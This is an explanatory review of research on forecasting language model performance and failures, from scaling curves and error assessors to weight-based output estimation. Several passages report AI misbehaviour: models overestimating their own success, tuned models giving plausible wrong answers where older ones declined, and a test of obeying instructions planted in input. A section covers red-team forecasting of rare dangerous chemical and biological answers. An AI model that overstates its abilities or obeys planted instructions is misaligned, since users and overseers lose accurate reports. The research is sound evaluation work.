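Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 models with more. For two arithmetic tasks, they used a lower cut-off. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from compute alone. In September 2024, Ruan and colleagues also checked the curves they had published that May against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3, and found that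 the curves still predicted well.

However, the method predicts a model's score on a hard task from the same model's scores on easier tests, so someone has to train the model first. To forecast an untrained model, a developer must also extrapolate the three numbers along the compute curve of a single model family, which often has only three to five members. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most forecasting methods need either a family of models at several scales or test scores from many models, and a developer with a new architecture and one training run has neither.

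### Tasks without a reliable trend

Four tasks are also a small sample. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve as loss improved on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

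That figure probably understates what forecasters can do. Sudden jumps count as failures even where a sigmoid might fit them, and some trends look flat only because the models tested span a narrow range. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a clearer one in another that covered a wider range of loss.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small choices in the experiment can change the trend itself. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. They also compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. For performance on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured loss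 on computer code. A developer who uses small models to choose training data could therefore pick a different collection depending on which text they use to measure loss.

Sometimes larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for examples and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. They scored the winning tasks by loss, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the results. They suggest four causes:

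- Memorised text overrides the instruction. When the task was to repeat a sentence with a spelling mistake in it, larger models corrected the mistake more often.
- The model imitates faulty reasoning that is common in its training text.
- An easier task resembles the real one. For example, a model may answer a question as if the word "not" weren't there.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In one task, every example of a good bet was also a bet that won, and the model then had to judge a good bet that lost.

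The contest collected failures, so it can't show how common they are. But it did show that even the direction of a trend can change as models grow. On several of the tasks, PaLM models got worse with size and then better again. On another task, which tested whether models could ignore instructions planted in their input, performance first improved and then declined.

### Success and failure at the same size

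Most of these studies train only one model at each size, which confounds the effect of size with that of the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at every size. They tested the models on 40-digit numbers, so the models had to learn a method that carried over to longer sums. They varied width and depth separately.

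At many sizes, some runs had largely learned to add the longer numbers and the rest had largely failed. Extra width or depth gradually raised the share of successful runs, but even a gradual rise can produce sudden jumps in score. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and a larger size raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 36% to 54%. But for a developer who trains one model at each size, the most likely result is 0% followed by 90%. About one time in six, the score would instead drop from 90% to 0%.

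There was also a real threshold. Single-layer models never succeeded, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers or two attention heads per layer. But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. In a second task, counting, extra width lowered the average score within one range, while extra depth raised it.

Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues, so they took two Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other scoring at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above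 25% every time. With more MMLU questions in the mix, the small model also succeeded every time, so more MMLU data can make up for smaller size here.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't create them. But runs near 0% had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which is a much simpler skill than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. Randomising two parts of a trained model is also a milder change than retraining it from scratch.

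Larger models' results are not always easier to predict. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a wrong one. With three layers, most runs scored around 70%. With six, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The extra depth made each model more consistent but made the result of a single training run harder to predict. Jordan's image classifiers varied little between seeds, but they were tested on ordinary pictures, whereas Zhao's tests required a rule that the training examples didn't settle.

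*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of such jumps inside models. The study used Pythia, a family of research models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

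The ability appeared when certain attention heads learned the right patterns, the weights that determine how much a head draws on each earlier position in the text. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns from the first saved copy of the model that could do the task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads made the right patterns easier to learn, while making each head larger soon stopped helping. This may be one reason wider models succeed more often.

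These experiments make a jump easier to trace after it has happened, but they don't predict which seeds will succeed. The models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple, so the same mechanism may not explain jumps in more complex abilities.

### How forecasts have held up

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether curves fitted to older models also predict the scores of newer ones. They combined results from about 5,000 existing models with 2,000 they evaluated themselves, covering 2022 to 2026. For a given amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below after post-training, which is close to the best that developers achieve in practice. They fitted a sigmoid to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, mostly about three months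 later.

On four of six tests, covering knowledge, science and reasoning, the share of newer models scoring below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the line because developers were getting better results from the same compute. A forecast for mathematics therefore went out of date even when model size and data stayed the same.

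The two-point figure is less impressive than it sounds. It measures error in the share of models below the line, not in their scores, and a two-point miss could mean that twice as many models beat the line as intended. Averaged over all six tests, the sigmoid missed by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The main comparison also covered only models within the same range of compute as the earlier ones, so it tested whether a curve holds for later models, not whether it extends to larger ones.

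This evidence also comes mainly from models whose weights are public. For GPT-4, OpenAI aimed to forecast a large training run from smaller ones, but outsiders can't repeat this without the details that OpenAI withheld.

An accurate curve for the best models still predicts any particular model's performance poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that among models without post-training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. A lender choosing between two models would still need to test both, and a forecast of their overall scores wouldn't show which applicants each would assess wrongly.

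## Can anyone tell in advance which answers a model will get wrong?

To predict a model's individual errors, and not just its error rate, researchers use an assessor. This is a second program, usually much smaller, that reads a question and estimates the probability that the model will answer it correctly. They train it by running the model on many questions with known answers, recording which it gets right, and fitting a classifier to the results.

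*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two question-answering systems. System A gets 66% of its questions right and System B gets 50%, but the assessor for A has an error of 0.132, while the assessor for B has an error of 0.029. Someone who can pass doubtful questions to a human expert may be better off with B, because its assessor shows fairly reliably which half of the answers to use.

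### Scoring an assessor

The error in this example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the assessor's estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the model is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A perfect assessor scores 0. An assessor that always gives the model's average accuracy, q, as its estimate scores q(1 − q), which is 0.224 for System A and 0.25 for System B. Compared with that baseline, A's assessor reduces the error by about 41% and B's by about 88%.

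Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

To see how useful an assessor is, suppose it ranks ten questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly, and the model gets the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 6th and 8th right. The user accepts answers from the top of the list and rejects the rest.

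| Questions accepted | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the share of questions rejected. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions the user can accept while keeping errors within a chosen limit. Here it is 60% of the questions for a limit of 20% errors and 40% for a limit of 10%.

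### How well assessors do on real models

PredictaBoard applies these measures to 41 models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models with up to 95 billion parameters. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The assessors received only the text of each question, which Pacchiardi and colleagues converted into numbers in four ways. For each model, they trained three classifiers on each of the four versions, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor.

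Most of the assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The best model-assessor pairs had a large predictably valid region when users tolerated a 20% error rate, but this target was fairly easy because the most accurate model already got 75% right. At 10% the region shrank drastically, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. Predictions were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors hadn't trained on, and different pairs did best there.

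Pacchiardi and colleagues compared predictability with accuracy, but they didn't test whether larger models are more predictable. Assessors had a high AUROC only for accurate models. Among the accurate, predictable models, though, higher accuracy went with lower AUROC. Some of the difference between weak and strong models probably comes from guessing. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so a weak model gets some questions right by luck, and no assessor could predict which. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of more than 100 tasks in which assessors kept working across models of different sizes.

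In the worst misses of one of the best pairs, which used GPT-4o, the assessor was most confident that the model would correctly answer short questions, many of which looked straightforward, but the model got them wrong. The assessor was least confident about very long questions, often about law or engineering, that the model got right. A person would probably have made the same mistakes.

### Easy questions that large models get wrong

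Users often assume that a model that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. The five tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming text, for example by rearranging a conference schedule. Each question came in 15 wordings.

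A task's difficulty is the percentage of people expected to fail it, based on a survey of human participants. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" has a difficulty of 50.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so human judgement of difficulty is a useful guide to which answers will be wrong. But users could safely trust the answers at almost no level of difficulty. Even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model got 60% right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and still made mistakes on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

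Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, where the model declines to answer or writes something that isn't an answer. Avoidance almost disappeared between the earliest GPT models and GPT-4, and plausible wrong answers replaced much of it. Models rarely avoided hard questions much more than easy ones. In a second survey, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. They judged answers reliably only on easy additions and on many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

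Both size and tuning contributed to this. Six BLOOM models and three Llama 2 models each have a raw version and a version tuned to follow instructions, with the same pre-training. The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Among the raw models, those with more training compute gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. For example, a small model might get 10 questions in 100 right, get 30 wrong and avoid 60, while a larger one gets 40 right, gets 45 wrong and avoids 15. The larger model is more accurate, but when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the small model. Because the models are compared by training compute, the results don't separate the effects of parameter count, data, depth or width.

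The title's claim that models became less reliable depends on counting avoidance as a good outcome. Much of the raw models' avoidance was irrelevant text, which shows a failure to do the task rather than caution. Still, users can recognize irrelevant text more easily than a plausible mistake.

Prompt wording mattered less for the tuned models, especially in the GPT family, but it still had some effect at every level of difficulty. Some wordings worked better on hard questions but worse on easy ones, so a user who chose a prompt by testing it on hard questions could get more easy ones wrong.

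### Newer models and small changes of wording

The newest models in that study date from 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models up to GPT-5, including reasoning models, but only for sensitivity to the prompt. It started with 541 instructions that software can check, such as a word limit, and added nine close variants of each. A variant might rephrase the request, add a harmless extra condition, or change "at least 400 words" to "around 450". A model passed only if it satisfied all ten versions.

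| Model | Original instruction | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

These failures are concentrated in certain instructions, which gives an assessor a pattern to learn. If a model's failures on different versions were independent, GPT-5, with its 95.9% chance of passing each version, would pass all ten only 66% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B would do so less than 1% of the time. Both models passed all ten more often than that.

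Larger models generally did better, but Qwen3 14B was more consistent than Qwen3 32B. Training also matters a lot, since Llama 3.1 70B passed only 57.1%, well below Llama 3.3 70B. More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3 32B worse. The test checks only the form of the answers, so a well-formatted answer could pass even if its content has mistakes.

### What people expect from a few examples

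Most users have no assessor, so they try a model on a few questions and infer from the answers where else it will work. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a public challenge in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalisation function. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so Vafa and colleagues focused on pairs that were likely to. They trained a version of BERT on the responses to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision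 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Even when one model is at least as good as another on every question, a larger share of the answers people use from it can be wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and so never rely on a wrong answer. The second model's user sees it do the harder calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and so also relies on its wrong answers about single-variable calculus.

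They then compared eight real models with people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT. The score rewards people's confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and the weight on wrong answers depends on how harmful mistakes are. If one mistake does as much harm as 99 right answers do good, people should use a model only when they are at least 99% sure it will be right. The table shows the scores for four of the models. Higher scores are better.

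| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The Llama 2 models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of data doesn't explain the trend among them, but they differ in both depth and width.

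But the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. People gave those questions roughly a 62% chance of a right answer from GPT-4, and 61% from Llama 2 7B. The formula also divides by the total weight of the model's answers, which removes nearly all the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. The table therefore suggests that people are slightly worse at anticipating each of GPT-4's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they would rely on more wrong answers in total. The calculus example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

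### Asking the model

Another option is to ask the model for its own estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at ranking tasks than less capable ones. More capable Claude models were better at it, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by test scores, so these trends don't directly show the effect of size.

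In a second experiment, each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to complete each one, and saw the results of those it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet didn't get better at telling which contracts it could complete, and gained mainly by accepting fewer of them.

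In a third experiment, ten models worked through software problems from SWE-bench and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every step. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than the others', and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that small models were more overconfident than a frontier model on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The frontier model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B have similar parameter counts, so size can't be the whole explanation. A model that fails more often also has more room to overestimate. A user could subtract a steady overestimate, but that wouldn't help predict which tasks the model will fail if its estimates are similar for easy and hard tasks.

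A model's activations can predict its failures better than its stated confidence does. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rate their confidence that they would follow an instruction, and the ratings predicted whether they did with AUROCs of only 0.549 and 0.518. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, on 400 examples. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.759 using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

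Probes give similar results on other tasks. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first token of the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 after 48 tokens of reasoning, though the test included only 45 wrong answers. Mathematics may be harder, since *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes beat chance on trivia but struggled with mathematical reasoning.

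Some of this success comes from information in the question, not from anything specific to the model. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used a probe to predict whether a chain of thought would succeed before the model began writing it. The probe's accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 76.4% across datasets. On the dataset where it did best, a BERT classifier without access to the model's activations reached 69.1%. A probe also requires running the model on the question, which a text-only assessor avoids.

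### Forecasting rare failures

Assessors and probes must be trained on examples of failures, and a small test may produce none. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of producing one. Over a million requests, at least one is almost certain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring the probability of a harmful output for each request, even if the model doesn't produce it. They call this the elicitation probability. For a specified output, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. They take the ten highest values in the test and fit a straight line relating log n to −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They then extend the line to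 predict p for a larger n.

In effect, each tenfold increase in n shrinks log p by the same proportion. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 above about 1 in 60.

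Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

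The forecasts depend on only ten values, so they can change depending on which requests are in the test. They also rely on real requests resembling the test requests, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model's refusals. The experiment increases the number of requests rather than the size of the network, so it doesn't show whether rare failures are easier to forecast in larger models. Even an accurate forecast gives only the probability for the worst request and doesn't identify that request.

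## Can an output be worked out from the weights without running the network?

All the methods so far involve running a network and generalising from the results. But the weights determine the output for every input, so it should be possible to learn something about the outputs from the weights alone. This is pointless for a single applicant, because running the network on her details is quick. It would be more useful for questions about many inputs, such as the average score over all possible applicants, the frequency of a very rare output, or whether the network would refuse anyone in a certain group. Testing estimates averages well but is poor at estimating how often rare outputs occur. It can settle the last question only by finding a refusal, because otherwise the network might still refuse an applicant who hasn't been tested.

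Researchers have made the most progress on averages, and mainly for networks with random weights, which is how every network starts out before training.

### Why wide random networks are simpler

Each unit in a wide network adds up many terms, one for each unit in the layer before. If the weights are random and independent, the total closely follows a Gaussian bell curve, for the same reason that the total of a hundred dice does even though a single die doesn't. The match gets closer as the layer gets wider. To stop the totals growing with width, developers draw the starting weights with a variance of c/n, where n is the width and c is a constant.

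In the infinite-width limit, a random network's outputs for any set of inputs are exactly jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances (a covariance measures how much two quantities vary together). The statistics of a very wide random network can therefore be computed with a short formula that updates the covariances at each layer.

The same formula shows what depth does to small differences. Suppose two applicants are almost identical. Each layer of a wide random network multiplies the squared difference between their activations by about

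χ = c × average of φ′(z)²

Here z is a unit's total, φ is the activation function applied to that total, and φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is 0.9, 50 layers shrink the squared difference to about 0.5% of its original size. This is the ordered regime, in which a deep network gives nearly the same output for both applicants. If χ is 1.1, the same 50 layers multiply the squared difference by about 117. This is the chaotic regime, in which a trivial difference between two applicants can decide the result. The growth slows once the activations are about as different as those of two unrelated applicants.

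The lender's network uses ReLU, the function max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative totals and 1 for positive ones, so in a random network the average squared slope is 1/2. The standard choice of c = 2 therefore gives χ = 1, which is on the boundary and lets signals pass through many layers without fading or exploding.

Even at ordinary depths, the output for one input doesn't always help predict the output for a similar one. Dunbar (2025) explains in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if their activation function averages zero. (ReLU doesn't, since it is never negative.) Dunbar proposes these networks as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability. Roughly, the conjecture is that any regularity in a network too striking to be a coincidence has a short explanation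 that someone could check.

Real networks have a finite width n, so each layer departs slightly from the Gaussian limit, typically in proportion to 1/n. Over L layers these departures add up to about L/n, so the accuracy of the limit depends on the ratio of depth to width. A random network with 4 hidden layers of 256 units has a ratio of 1/64 and is close to the limit. With 32 layers of the same width, the ratio is 1/8 and the limit is a much poorer approximation. The largest Llama 3 model has a ratio of about 1/130, but it is a trained transformer, so the low ratio doesn't mean the theory describes it.

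### One network or all possible networks?

Most of this theory fixes the input and averages over a network's possible initial weights. But a lender that uses one network to assess applicants knows that network's weights and wants to average over the applicants instead.

The two averages can be very different. In a random network without biases, the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so for any applicant the average score over all possible networks is zero. But one network might have an average score of 0.4 over all applicants, and another −0.3. The theory is correct for both networks, so the lender can't use it to work out which one she has.

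*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2026) addresses the lender's version of the problem. It presents algorithms that use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over random Gaussian inputs, without running it on any of them. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks like the lender's in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer.

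The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. At any network depth, its mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N, so cutting the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

### Cumulant propagation on the lender's network

Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and updates it at each step of the network. The summary consists of cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of a single quantity measures how lopsided its distribution is. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

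More formally, the definition builds each cumulant from averages of products. For two activations X and Y,

average of XY = (mean of X × mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The average product of three activations, X, Y and Z, is a sum with one term for each way of dividing them into groups. The third-order cumulant is what remains after subtracting the products of means and covariances.

The lender's network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose income and debt are now measured relative to their averages and are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

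The first step is a matrix multiplication, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs. The cumulants of these totals can be calculated exactly from those of the inputs. If the inputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the weights are W, the totals have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. The formula for third-order cumulants uses three copies of W, the formula for fourth-order ones uses four, and so on. In the example, the first unit's total, income − debt, has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the second unit's total, 2 × debt − income, has mean 0 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. Their covariance is −1 − 2 = −3.

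The second step is the activation function. A ReLU applied to a Gaussian total with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average output of about 0.399σ, which is 0.564 for the first unit and 0.892 for the second. The final step is another matrix multiplication, which gives an average score of 2 × 0.564 − 0.892, or about 0.24. Monte Carlo sampling would need around 64,000 random applicants to estimate this average with a standard error of 0.01.

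This answer is exact because the network has only one hidden layer, so the inputs to its ReLUs are exactly Gaussian. A ReLU's output is not Gaussian, since it is zero half the time. In a deeper network, the inputs to the next layer's ReLUs are sums of these outputs, so they are only approximately Gaussian.

A deeper network also needs the covariances after the activation function, which are harder to work out. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of standard polynomials. For two Gaussian totals X and Y, it gives

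covariance of φ(X) and φ(Y) = a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …

C is the covariance of X and Y, and a and b depend on the activation function and on the mean and variance of each total. In the lender's network, the true value is −0.50. The first term alone gives −0.75, and the first two terms sum to −0.52. One term is a poor approximation here because the two totals are strongly correlated. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n for width n, which is 1/16 at a width of 256, so each extra term is much smaller than the last.

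That doesn't work for a unit's variance (its covariance with itself), which doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. If they track cumulants up to an odd order, they also keep one number that summarises the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as networks got wider.

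### Where to stop

A network of width n has n means, n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants. At a width of 256, there are 65,536 covariances, about 17 million third-order cumulants and over 4 billion fourth-order ones. The method therefore tracks cumulants only up to a maximum order K and treats most of the rest as zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/n^K as the width n grows. The basic algorithm needs about as many operations as Monte Carlo sampling to reach the same accuracy. A second version stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form, and for small enough errors it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proofs assume random weights and polynomial activation functions, so they don't cover ReLU. The experiments do use ReLU, and their results match the predicted scaling.

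They don't have a proof for depth. They conjecture that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance of a single output, is at most

c_K(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers and c_K is an unknown constant that depends only on K. Leaving out the constant, 4 hidden layers of width 256 with K = 2 give (4/256)² = 1/4,096. With 8 hidden layers the result is (8/256)² = 1/1,024, four times as large. Doubling the width to 512 as well would bring it back to 1/4,096.

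Sampling with N inputs has an error of 1/N in the same units, so these figures correspond to 4,096 and 1,024 runs of the network. Updating the covariances takes about as much computation as 500 runs at this width. If the constant were 1, the method would be about eight times as efficient as sampling at 4 layers but only twice as efficient at 8. The true constant could easily change both figures, but the advantage shrinks with depth for any constant, because sampling doesn't get less accurate in deeper networks.

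### Results at width 256

To test this, Wu and colleagues built random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They got the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. The table compares the performance of the compressed versions at width 256 with that of sampling that used the same number of operations.

| Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | Result |
|---|---|---|
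| 2 | 1/128 | error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling |
| 4 | 1/64 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | 1/32 | error larger than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Tracking more cumulants isn't always better. If the conjecture is right, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 4 when K is 2 but by 16 when K is 4, and narrow networks can get worse results from a higher K. These comparisons also count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

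Wu and colleagues also tested cumulant propagation on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the total is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. For an event with a probability of one in a million, guessing zero gives a smaller error than sampling with 5,695 runs. With a similar number of operations, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

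Jones and colleagues had the same aim when they forecast dangerous answers, but they had to extrapolate from the worst cases in a test. Cumulant propagation works from the weights and needs no test cases. But Wu and colleagues worked with random networks of a few hundred thousand weights, while Jones and colleagues worked with real language models.

### What a public contest found about depth

The Alignment Research Center has since run a contest with the company AIcrowd to find better algorithms, in which contestants could also use sampling. The first main round used random networks with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, variations of sampling tended to do best. The organisers then moved to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. That lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64,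 the same ratio as in Wu and colleagues' networks with 4 hidden layers.

The change seems to have worked. The contestant 504aldo reports in *Everything we tried* that cumulant methods scored about 200 times better than sampling in the second round, where the score combines error with the compute used. Tracking only means and covariances gave a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants cut this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and an approximation of the fourth order that takes little compute then halved it. These figures are self-reported, a language model wrote the code, and the contest was still open in early October 2026. But the organisers grade the entries on the public leaderboard, so the errors are more credible than the explanations for them.

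*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by another contestant, summarises dozens of write-ups for the 32-layer round. One team found that the error grew as depth to the power of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4. The conjecture implies powers of about 3 and 4, so these results give it some independent support. The team's improved method lowered the power to 2.21 and cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with K = 3, but its error was still about eight times that of running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

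The estimates probably get worse with depth because these networks sit on the boundary between order and chaos. A small error in one layer's averages passes to the next at nearly full size, and each layer adds its own error. Wu and colleagues believe that a method without sampling could avoid getting worse with depth, but they haven't found one.

### Trained networks remain unsolved

Nobody has a method of this kind that reliably beats sampling on trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls the task challenging even for tiny models. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that used covariances to train small networks, for example to recognise handwritten digits, but that work came with no such guarantee.

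The method fails because training gives the weights a structure that random weights don't have. In the lender's small network, for example, the two units have a correlation of about −0.95 because both compare income with debt, which is why the one-term approximation of their covariance was so inaccurate. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and a method that drops everything above order K will miss them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to track the important ones by updating a list of them at each step of training, but this is still a plan.

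It also makes a bolder conjecture, that for any method of estimating a network's behaviour by testing, there is an equally good method that reasons from the weights, given a record of how training produced them. If this is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The results for random networks are a first step, but they are weak evidence for a claim this broad because random weights contain no learned strategy to work out.

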